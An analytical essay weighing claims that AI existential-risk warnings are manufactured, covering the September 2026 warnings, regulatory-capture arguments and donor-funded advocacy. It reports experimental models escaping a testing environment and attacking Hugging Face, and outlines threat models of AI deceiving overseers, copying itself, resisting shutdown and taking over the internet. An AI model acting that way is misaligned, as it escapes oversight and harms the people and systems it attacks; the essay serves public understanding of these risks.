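# Is AI existential risk a coordinated deception? How to judge claims that the concern is manufactured

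## What the claim says, and the questions it runs together

Existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. Some AI researchers and company heads say that advanced AI could cause this. The deception claim is that people who don't believe these warnings deliberately produce them, or that the people behind the warnings hide their role. Some accusers blame AI companies that want their products to look powerful. Others blame wealthy donors or political opponents of the US president. Critics had made such accusations for years before the president made one himself in September 2026.

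### The events of September 2026

In July, experimental OpenAI models broke out of a secure testing space, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that stores code. Anthropic, OpenAI's chief rival and the maker of the Claude models, also announced an escape at about the same time. By 6 September, the writer Robin Sloan thought a consensus for slowing down was forming even at the top of the industry. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the labs had shared safety standards.

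Two days later, on Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Coxon had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. In a thread on X, Coxon wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone within the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". Huamani's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reports that Coxon left before any Anthropic shares had vested.

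Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, then publicly backed Coxon and put the odds of human extinction within ten years at over 10%. He added that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping a superintelligent system under human control. Many readers saw this as a communications blunder. Others saw it as calculated fear marketing, since Anthropic was weeks from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion, as Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* noted.

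On Friday 11 September another former Anthropic employee, Joe Benton, wrote that humanity "may not survive this transition". Hours before the next event, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff the company was open to slowing down (Slashdot, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown*, 2026).

On Saturday 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), a 3,800-word essay calling on the industry to slow the rate at which it makes models more capable. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and the Hugging Face attack suggested to him that a more capable swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet in six to twelve months. He proposed three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's,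 which Anthropic promised to allow whatever its rivals did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development. Third, governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Altman promised to take the first step too, and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", according to ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026).

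Donald Trump answered within two days. On Sunday 13 September, in Ireland, he described people who wanted to slow AI as a negative force. On Monday he published six posts on his network, Truth Social. In one he dismissed AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" as a "HOAX". In another he alleged "a SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers", which he said pleased only China. RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026) records that he accused Amodei of posing as a "perfect little angel" and grouped the warnings with climate change and the Russia investigation of his first term. *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* (Stan, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance and the House speaker, Mike Johnson, supported him.

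### What the warnings are about

These warnings concern systems that outperform humans at nearly every kind of thinking, which the industry calls superintelligence. The worry starts with alignment, the problem of making such a system pursue the goals its makers intend. In *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh*, Kaste described this as a fairly simple logical difficulty, since anyone who builds something smarter than people needs a way to keep it on their side. The people giving the warnings fear several routes to catastrophe. A person might use AI to design a biological weapon or cripple power and water supplies. A system acting on its own might deceive its overseers, copy itself elsewhere and resist being shut down. Or AI might improve AI faster than people can follow, which is called recursive self-improvement, until nobody can correct the result. Paul Christiano,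 a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in the week of Coxon's resignation, wrote that he expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently unless alignment methods become more robust first, and that most people could then die. Permanent loss of control counts as an existential catastrophe even if everyone survives.

### Five questions inside one accusation

A person who calls the fear of AI takeover a hoax may mean that no takeover will happen, or that the people who predict one are being dishonest because they know it will not. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has called the risks overblown. When Trump telephoned him during a public interview on 14 September, the two agreed that there was too much alarm, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). Someone can think the risks are overblown and still believe that Amodei means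 what he says.

Trump's posts also conflict with the marketing version of the charge, which assumes that talk of doom is profitable. He asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". If the rules would ruin the companies, then the companies are not warning for profit, and the accuser needs to find another motive. Both accounts can be false, but they cannot both be true of the same company and the same rules.

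It helps to break the accusation into five questions:

1. Is the risk real? This depends on what AI systems can do, how they behave and how people handle them.
2. Do the speakers believe it is real? Sincerity means believing what one says, whether or not it is true.
3. Do the speakers coordinate? Coordination means acting by agreement on what to say or when to say it. It can be open or secret, and sincere people do it as readily as cynics.
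4. Do the speakers gain? Gains include money, votes, attention, influence, and rules that hurt a competitor more than oneself.
5. Do the speakers conceal anything? They might hide who pays them, who drafted the message, or a private opinion that differs from the public one.

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. To start with the first two, Hubinger's estimate of somewhat over 10% leaves a large chance that nobody dies, so ten uneventful years would not show that he had lied. And a salesman who invents a danger may turn out to have described a real one. Published estimates also measure different things, so two honest people can give different numbers. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize, has given a 10–20% chance that AI causes human extinction, while Amodei's 25% was for things going "really, really badly", which is a wider category.

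A person can also sincerely believe a warning and still gain from it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, was willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine, but objected that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, was about to sell shares to the public, and was talking of a $30 trillion market. He therefore argued against letting the industry regulate itself, a sensible worry even if Amodei is entirely honest.

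The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, a harsher critic, separates belief from coordination. He wrote that Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt" but that the resignation was part of an orchestrated media strategy. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, attributed that strategy to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and whose donors fund much of the work on AI safety. On this account, Coxon held his views before either company hired him and chose his timing with help from a network. If all of this is correct, Coxon was sincere and also had allies and a plan, and whether he deceived anyone would depend on what he and his allies kept from the public.

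Timing is a poor guide to coordination. Between 6 and 14 September, Pachocki, Coxon, Hubinger, Benton, Altman, Amodei and Musk all made related statements, and Microsoft published a code of conduct for keeping AI under human control. The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) also reports a petition to the US government from more than 1,000 AI workers. A secret agreement could produce such a cluster. Shared alarm could too, because all of these people had watched the same July attack, and so could imitation, since Hubinger was openly replying to Coxon, and Altman and Musk to Amodei. The petition was coordinated in the ordinary sense that people agreed on a text and signed it.

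In his essay, Amodei repeatedly calls for "coordination", by which he means an agreement among companies about how fast to develop AI. He expects this to need government support because some forms of it are legally difficult. A hurried reader might mistake these calls for an admission that companies have agreed on what to tell the public, but that would be a different agreement, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

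### What counts as coordinated deception

Deception, in the sense that matters for this dispute, means producing concern that one does not share, or hiding who is behind it. Coordinated deception therefore needs two ingredients: an agreement among the people involved, and either disbelief or concealment. In logical shorthand, with *C* for coordination, *B* for belief and *H* for hiding who is behind the message:

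coordinated deception = *C* and (not *B*, or *H*)

The definition doesn't depend on whether the risk is real or whether the speakers gain anything. Five yes-or-no questions allow 32 combinations of answers, and 12 of them satisfy the definition. Among those 12, the risk is real in six and the speakers gain nothing in six. These counts don't measure how likely any combination is, but they rule out two common inferences, from "they profit" to "they are deceiving us" and from "they are deceiving us" to "there is no danger".

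Three invented cases test whether the definition draws the line in a reasonable place.

In the first case, a foundation whose staff fear AI catastrophe pays for films, research posts and a newspaper advertisement. The recipients agree on a launch date, and every item carries the foundation's name. The campaign is coordinated and funded, and quite possibly gives the foundation's staff influence. It is not deceptive, because the people involved believe the message and the audience can see who paid for it. It would become deceptive if the foundation told its recipients to pose as unconnected citizens. That would be astroturfing, which means presenting a paid or centrally run campaign as a spontaneous movement of ordinary people. Real cases can fall in between, for instance when a funder appears in a tax filing that few people read but not in the advertisement.

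The second case is an executive who privately puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% but, acting alone, tells investors 20% because it makes the product sound formidable. This would support a charge of deception against that executive, but not a charge of coordination. If ten executives at rival companies did the same for the same commercial reason, without speaking to one another, the public would hear widespread exaggeration, but there would still be no conspiracy. An investigator who looked for secret meetings would find none and might wrongly clear all ten of deception.

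In the third case, a scientist who believes that AI may end humanity says so in a series of lectures. A company that would benefit from stricter rules on its competitors pays for the lectures, and the two agree on the themes and keep the payment secret. Everything the scientist says is sincere and may be true, but the arrangement is still coordinated deception because the audience believes the scientist is independent. If an agent made the arrangements and the scientist does not know about the sponsor, the deceivers are the sponsor and the agent. The five questions therefore have to be asked about particular people and organisations, because "the industry" and "the safety movement" are too large for a single answer to cover everyone in them.

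People can also conceal how worried they are, which would count against the accusation. Coxon, a former employee, wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose careful phrases for the press to sound sensible, while he hears the same people express fear in private. If this one account is accurate, they have not been candid with the public, but they have understated their fear rather than manufactured it.

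### The parties

*The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026), a guide for the US broadcaster NPR, describes a range of competing voices and ideologies instead of two opposing sides. Five groups matter most for judging the deception claim, and each has its own interests.

People who call the concern manufactured usually accuse AI companies. Anthropic and OpenAI build the systems, warn about them, and in September were both preparing to list on the stock market. But Nvidia sells the chips AI runs on, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, plays down the danger. If a commercial stake discredits the warnings of Anthropic's Dario Amodei, it should discredit Huang's reassurances equally.

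Safety groups and their donors are the second party. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley has worked on alignment since long before chatbots were a business; NPR first visited it in 2011. METR tests AI models, and Amodei's essay names it as a possible embedded evaluator. Such groups depend on grants, often from donors in or near effective altruism, and their standing rises when the public takes the risk seriously.

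Some researchers study the harm AI does now, such as discrimination, surveillance and fraud. Timnit Gebru, a former research scientist at Google, is among the best known. Many distrust both the companies and talk of extinction, which they think draws attention away from people AI already hurts. Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) already distinguished three groups: people worried about far-future risks, people alarmed by chatbots and deepfakes, and people with business or national security aims.

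The fourth party is industry political groups, which spend money from the technology industry on elections, advertising and lobbying over AI law. Some want fewer rules and others want more, so tests for hidden sponsorship apply to campaigns on both sides.

The last party, the White House, is not a neutral judge. The administration opposes AI regulation. Before September, the Pentagon had also tried to label Anthropic a security risk, and the government had temporarily banned one of the company's more advanced models. Data centres had become an issue in the November midterm elections. According to Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, had been calling the alarm the product of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" before the president took up the theme. In Basu's reading, Trump had come to see the AI boom as his own achievement and the warnings as an attempt to deny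 him the credit.

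## The view that AI companies manufacture the fear

Accusers propose three motives for an AI company to exaggerate or invent a catastrophe, which the blogger Scott Alexander lists and disputes in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). One is that danger advertises the product. Another is that talk of extinction distracts newspapers and lawmakers from the harm AI does now. The most popular is that frightened governments will write rules that only a few large companies can meet.

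A company that used fear of AI as a distraction would want lawmakers to do little, while one that used it to capture its regulator would want them to act. An accuser who switches between these two accusations can explain a company's support for a law as easily as its opposition to it, so each accusation needs its own test.

### Danger as advertising

Most companies play down the dangers of what they sell. According to the advertising story, AI is an exception because the alleged danger implies that the product is powerful. Readers infer for themselves that a model clever enough to outwit humanity can also do a firm's accounts, and they may trust that inference more than a boast because it comes from a warning.

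In 2021 Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's boasts and turns them into warnings. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* credits Vinsel with the term and connects it to an example from the writer Cory Doctorow, who mocks the idea that Meta owns something like a mind-control ray. Investors like that idea because such a ray would sell a lot of goods, so a critic who repeats it in horror helps Meta raise money. Vinsel was mainly complaining about academics and journalists, most of whom presumably believed what they wrote, so criti-hype can spread without any deception. People who think AI companies manufacture the fear also claim that the companies now write the frightening material themselves.

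In June 2026 the computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, called this "doom trolling". He asked readers to imagine Ford publishing a report that its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames, and that it could do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers existed. Newport found Anthropic's new report on AI that improves itself beyond human control no less absurd. He argued that if the companies believe their warnings, they should stop work at once and try to stop everyone else, and that if they don't, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders.

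The dilemma leaves out a company that believes the danger is real but expects its rivals to continue without it, and less carefully. Newport ridicules that reasoning with his Ford example, perhaps rightly. But people often sincerely believe bad arguments, so showing that a company's argument is bad does not show that the company is lying.

GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019, is an early case that seems to fit Newport's complaint. OpenAI published a small version and held back the full one, saying that people might use it to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. Newspapers reported that the model was too dangerous to release, and some researchers accused OpenAI of courting those headlines. In July Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI. In November OpenAI released the full model, having seen no strong evidence of misuse, and the next year it began to sell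 access to GPT-3, a far more powerful successor. Anthropic met similar suspicion in April 2026 when it restricted its Claude Mythos Preview model.

The order of events in 2019 fits the advertising story well, but the content of the warning fits it less well. OpenAI warned about spam and fake news, which people have since used language models to produce in great quantity, not about extinction. The caution also wasn't only for show. Alexander describes Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's research director, as constantly insisting inside the company that its work was too dangerous to release.

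If warnings of danger help sell AI, the companies that profit most from confidence in AI should be the ones warning most. Garrison Lovely tested this in *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* (2024) by collecting statements from the heads of the largest technology companies. Nine of the ten most valuable companies in the world were then technology firms, yet Elon Musk was the only serving Big Tech leader who had explicitly said that AI poses an existential risk. Microsoft's Satya Nadella was "not at all worried" about the arrival of human-level AI. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, and Jeff Bezos of Amazon thought it was overhyped.

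An accuser can answer that only specialised AI labs need to dramatise AI, because Apple and Amazon have plenty of other things to sell. Nvidia is harder to explain this way. Its value had grown by 701% in two years and its sales depend on customers believing that AI will be enormously powerful, but its chief executive, Jensen Huang, compared AI to a microwave oven.

The labs' statements also became less alarming before 2025, the opposite of what this view predicts. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. By November 2023 he said he did not think everyone would go extinct, and his September 2024 essay on the coming age of AI named disruption to jobs as the only specific drawback. OpenAI completed a $6.6 billion funding round about a week after that essay appeared. Amodei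 published his own most hopeful essay that October. Lovely attributes the change to pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators, roughly as one would expect if investors prefer to hear about benefits.

By late 2026 only part of Lovely's pattern still held. Huang had not changed his position, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who now runs a $3 billion AI company, still says he isn't worried. But Altman and Musk had joined Amodei in backing a slowdown, and Microsoft had published its code of conduct. The warnings also grew louder shortly before the two labs' planned share sales, which fits the claim that they are advertising. But this was also shortly after the Hugging Face attack, so the timing doesn't settle whether that claim is true.

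How investors reacted is more informative. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, acknowledges that AI stocks fell in the days after the September warnings. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, reports that the investor Gavin Baker had complained a month earlier that Amodei was turning the public against AI, feeding opposition to data centres and making business harder for the whole industry. If the warnings were advertising, some of the people they were aimed at wanted them to stop. Customers were not put off, though. Anthropic's annual revenue pace rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in August, which Kahn attributes partly to demand for its coding tools. People can judge those tools by trying them, without relying on warnings about AI.

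### Danger as distraction

According to the distraction story, AI companies want the public to worry about a future superintelligence rather than the harm AI already does. Rules against present harm would cost the companies money now, whereas rules against superintelligence might never apply.

In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decisions, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that AI executives escape regulation by drawing attention away from present problems and toward future ones. Kayser-Bril contrasts this with the American cigarette executives who met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and decided to ask for more research instead of fighting the evidence against smoking directly. US and European policy documents from 2016 and 2021 did not list societal collapse among the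 risks of AI. But in September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated a statement on extinction that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed, and moments later she praised the American companies' voluntary rules. The European Union was negotiating its AI Act at the time.

Kayser-Bril thinks a plot is less likely than executives noticing how well the story worked and pushing ahead, which would be opportunism without coordination. He also accuses Musk of having done this before, by promoting the hyperloop, a transport system that existed only in theory, to stop a high-speed rail project in California.

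Some of his evidence is weaker than it looks. The charge of hypocrisy applies to Musk, who signed the March 2023 call for a pause in training large models and founded an AI company the same year, but neither Altman nor Amodei signed it. The AI Act became law in 2024 with duties for systems used in hiring, lending and policing. Negotiators added further duties for the most powerful general-purpose models during the months when extinction was in the news. The Commission didn't propose delaying parts of the Act until November 2025, more than two years after von der Leyen's speech.

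Lennard, writing in The Intercept after the September 2026 warnings, argues that whether the executives are sincere or cynical, extinction is a very convenient subject for them at a time when Americans of both parties are resisting data centres and New York is restricting AI in classrooms. This is a claim about who gains, so it could be correct even if every executive were honest. It also assumes that hearing about extinction makes people care less about present harms, an effect researchers can measure.

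The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), tested for that effect in three experiments with 10,800 participants. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans; the second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons; and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. One group read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a short introduction. Other groups read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated existential risks, immediate harms and benefits. The third experiment used all three of the study's measures: whether AI could cause an outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how much it would matter.

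The extinction headlines made people somewhat more worried about extinction. On a five-point scale, ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe rose by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Worry about immediate harms did not fall. In the first experiment, people who had read about extinction also rated AI as 0.18 points more capable of causing immediate harms, though the increase in the third experiment was not statistically reliable. In every group of the third experiment, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

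One result, however, might reflect a real distraction effect. In the second experiment, readers of the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the study's many comparisons, the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. But the larger third experiment found a difference of 0.11 points in the opposite direction, too small to distinguish from zero.

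Participants in the experiments read five headlines once, which is not the same as years of coverage. They could also rate every problem as serious, whereas a parliamentary committee has to choose which problems get its limited hearings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction, treating the experiments as evidence against distraction in individual minds but leaving open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

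The evidence about institutions is patchier, though most of it supports the same conclusion. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), by Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, reconstructs the distraction argument in two steps. First, talk of existential risk supposedly attracts investment, lets executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, turns public discussion towards the future and makes politicians legislate for it. Second, these effects supposedly draw attention away from present harms.

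The paper finds both steps poorly supported. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the rise in both investment and worry. Executives also dominate policy debates about tobacco and energy, but there they play down the risks. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed the one on catastrophic risk, the opposite of what we would expect if catastrophic risk had distracted him from other harms. The paper concedes that some trade-offs could occur. Its co-author Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 call for a pause, so the paper deserves the same caution as an industry study.

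Grant records provide evidence that doesn't depend on the authors' judgement. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, after months of headlines about extinction. Timnit Gebru's research institute received $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in 2023. In November 2023, ten foundations promised more than $200 million for work on current harms. Foundations plan grants months ahead, and nobody knows what they would have given if extinction had received less attention, so these figures show little more than that funding didn't suddenly collapse.

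The clearest sign that catastrophic risks are crowding out other concerns about AI is the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, where three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with catastrophic dangers. The organisers defended this focus by saying that a global meeting should address global risks and that other bodies were already handling bias and misinformation. That is reasonable if those bodies are in fact dealing with these problems.

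Warnings about extinction may also be a poor way for a company to distract the public from worries about jobs. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found that campaigns built around extinction have not produced lasting public engagement, and that concern rises more when messages mention jobs, relationships and mental health.

### Danger as a route to regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when a regulated industry, or some firms in it, shapes the rules for its own benefit. Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's main AI research team and now invests in start-ups, said in October 2023 that some large companies were spreading fear of extinction to avoid competing with open-source AI. That same month LeCun, then at Meta, accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind of attempting regulatory capture. Both men had a stake in the outcome, since Ng's start-ups benefit from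 free models and Meta was giving its models away.

David Sacks, then the president's AI adviser, made the same accusation two years later. On 14 October 2025 he wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025). He also said the company was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups. In August 2026 he argued that fear persuades the government to pass strict rules that only Anthropic can easily comply with, which eliminates competition from start-ups and open models.

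Since 1971, when George Stigler of the University of Chicago published his theory of regulation, economists have taken seriously the idea that industries seek regulation for their own benefit. In his theory, a government can give an industry subsidies, barriers against new competitors, limits on substitute products and help in keeping prices up. Each of these is worth a great deal to a few firms but costs each consumer very little, so firms organise to get them and consumers don't organise to stop them. Politicians get votes and money in return. In AI, a licence to train large models would be a barrier to entry, and restrictions on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would limit a substitute.

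Stigler's firms don't have to lie. They only have to want a rule and be better organised than the people who pay for it.

Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro, had about half the American cigarette market when it supported the 2009 law that gave the Food and Drug Administration power over cigarettes. Its smaller rivals Reynolds and Lorillard opposed the bill and nicknamed it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". The law limited advertising, which makes it hard for a small brand to win customers from a famous one, and required official review of most new products while leaving existing ones on sale. Leading health charities supported the same bill because cigarettes kill people. The danger was real, even though the law suited Philip Morris and the company's internal papers had by then exposed decades of deceit.

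If AI companies were following this example, the market leaders would ask for strict rules, which the smaller firms would oppose. OpenAI's Altman came closest in May 2023, when he proposed to the US Senate that a new agency should license the most capable models. Under Stigler's theory, a leading firm would want this kind of licensing. But two years later Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a model's release would be disastrous.

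Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed California's SB 1047, a strict AI safety bill that the legislature passed in 2024. It would have required developers to write and follow safety plans for models that cost more than $100 million to train, and would have let the state sue them over catastrophes. Anthropic asked for amendments to remove a proposed state agency and limit lawsuits brought before any harm had occurred. It got several of them, then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Elon Musk, who owned a smaller AI company, supported the bill. Governor Newsom vetoed it, which is hard to describe as a victory for companies that wanted regulation.

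In a December 2026 post, reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026), Amodei described his close involvement in the bill. He had judged that it was almost certain to fail unless at least one large AI company was neutral towards it, so he drafted several alternative structures himself, discussed them with the bill's sponsor, wrote much of Anthropic's letter to the legislature and telephoned the governor. Readers were furious that the head of a private company had designed a law for his own industry. Their complaint is fair, and the episode is good evidence of influence. But that influence made the bill easier on every large developer, whereas Sacks's mechanism requires rules that are harder on competitors.

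California's next attempt, SB 53, became law in September 2025 with Anthropic's endorsement. It requires developers of the largest models to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills up to June 2026, finds that the strictest proposals failed, while modest ones that mirror what companies already do became law. An accuser can fairly cite this finding, because a rule that matches a company's existing practice hardly burdens that company and may force less careful rivals to catch up.

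The damage to start-ups is harder to find. SB 53's heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Kahn reports Amodei's defence that Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow down the frontier companies and favour smaller competitors, usually through exemptions based on revenue or training cost. These exemptions do not protect everyone, since a rich company that gives away a frontier model would still have to comply. Kahn, who sides with Amodei, grants that large firms probably find compliance easier, though start-ups that the law exempts do not have to comply.

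Anthropic also sought stricter rules than the law that suited it. In his December post, Amodei wrote that after SB 53 the company had pushed for stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, and had played a key part in passing the country's strongest law, in Illinois. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) reports that the company also pledged $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safety rules. Anthropic would have had little reason to pay for stricter rules if it were satisfied with ones that described what it already did.

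On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) sets out its terms. The government could block a model only if there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court.

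In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026), Hashim compares Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July. Both require outside evaluators to check the companies' models. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would need no licence, would certify themselves, and could be paid by the companies. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI warned that evaluators would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. A court deciding whether to block a model would have to consider the harm to the developer and its users, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not require it to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI, including California's and Illinois's, and give the Commerce Department no power to set stricter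 standards later.

This draft fits the broad meaning of capture better than anything else in the companies' lobbying record, because a company privately wrote lenient rules for its own industry. But it fits Sacks's account badly. He predicted an oppressive licensing system that would crush small firms, while the draft included no licensing requirement and made it difficult to block any release. The loudest objections came from safety advocates, whose fears Anthropic was supposedly exploiting.

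The draft would make a dangerous model hard to block, which is odd for a company that fears losing control of AI and raises the question of whether Anthropic believes its own warnings. Hashim attributes this to self-protection. The Trump administration had already restricted one of Anthropic's models that summer, and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that the company was more afraid of rules enforced against itself than of a government too weak to enforce them against everyone. Some parts of the draft were stricter than the FRONTIER Act, including those on security, escaped models and AI that does AI research.

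Anthropic gave modest explanations for its draft bill. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, said that congressional offices had wanted to see the company's published proposals written as a bill (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). He promised to rewrite the section on state laws. Amodei later took responsibility for the mistakes and admitted that he had never read the draft, because it wasn't a serious attempt to pass a law. Anthropic also had little success influencing the government it is accused of capturing. Terry (2026) notes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that when Amodei asked Congress again in December to regulate every frontier company, his proposals got a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

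### Whether such a plot would pay

Alexander argues that all three plots would be "incredibly dumb" strategies. He also argues that experts outside the companies are equally worried and that the executives were worried before they had companies, but his objection about strategy doesn't depend on either claim.

A firm that tells the public its product may kill everyone gives people a reason to ban it. Swoboda and colleagues make the same point about the claim that existential risk distracts from present harms, since frightened voters and politicians are likely to demand more regulation now, including of those harms. The warnings of 2026 made the president hostile to Anthropic and gave Baker and other investors a reason to blame Amodei for local opposition to data centres. A company that wanted customers, calm regulators and a high share price could have played down the danger, as Huang did.

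But companies do foolish things, and a plan that hurts a company over ten years can still benefit it in the first year. An alarming announcement brings headlines the same day and perhaps a funding round the same quarter, while a hostile law may take years. The company that makes the announcement also keeps the attention, but the whole industry shares the backlash. A founder or early investor who sells shares in time may avoid the backlash altogether. So Alexander's objection counts against the idea of a patient, industry-wide conspiracy, but much less against the idea that an individual company is looking for quick publicity.

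This reply makes the accusation more believable and easier to check, because a company that exaggerates for quick gains should do so when it needs money and any harm to itself is still far off. Altman's cheerful essay just before a large funding round doesn't fit. Amodei's September 2026 essay has the right timing, weeks before a share sale, but the harm came quickly. The president was attacking him within two days, AI stocks were falling within days, and he was asking for a slowdown in the business he was about to offer to shareholders. GPT-2 fits much better, because OpenAI got its headlines immediately and a nine-month delay did it almost no harm.

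## The view that donors and political groups manufacture the fear

The main objection to the claim that AI companies manufacture the fear is that a company puts its business at risk by frightening the public about its own product. This objection doesn't apply to a rich donor who pays other people to spread the fear. David Sacks made the donor version of the deception claim famous in November 2025. Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reports that Sacks blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", a network of effective altruist billionaires who had supposedly spent $1 billion on it. Sacks pointed to polls in which 83% of Chinese respondents, but only 39% of Americans, thought that AI's benefits outweigh its harms. He argued that "propaganda money" explained the American figure.

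Sacks relied on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who has spent years mapping the groups that warn about AI. In *The AI Doomers' Playbook* (Techdirt, 2023), she argued that Sam Altman at least used talk of apocalypse to sell real products, while for campaigners such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the panic itself was the product. Her later map lists hundreds of think tanks, university labs, nonprofits and blogs. She traces much of their money to Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, Skype's Jaan Tallinn, Ethereum's Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the FTX cryptocurrency exchange. Moskovitz's foundation, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), gave by far the most. Weiss-Blatt concludes that the movement is top-down and has no grassroots.

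Other accusers have focused on politics. In October 2023 Politico described a network of AI advisers in Washington that Open Philanthropy funded. Naked Capitalism's *"Effective Altruism" Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023) said the story had received too little attention. Two years later Leading the Future, a super PAC that technology investors and executives had set up to fight AI regulation, chose as its first target Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written an AI safety bill. In *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025), the group's spokesman called Bores a tool of effective altruism. Bores replied that his opponents seemed to be "searching for a boogeyman".

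The most detailed accusation concerns Humans First, which presents itself as a nonpartisan movement of everyday people. *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, an article in the conservative newsletter The Dossier, reports that Oliver Zhang and Arunim Agarwal incorporated the group in California while they worked at the Center for AI Safety, which has received more than $12 million from Moskovitz's foundation. They incorporated a lobbying arm two months later and did not advertise their jobs at the Center. Joe Allen, a correspondent for Steve Bannon's programme *War Room*, became a co-founder. In The Dossier's view, donors on the left had built a fake uprising to win over the right.

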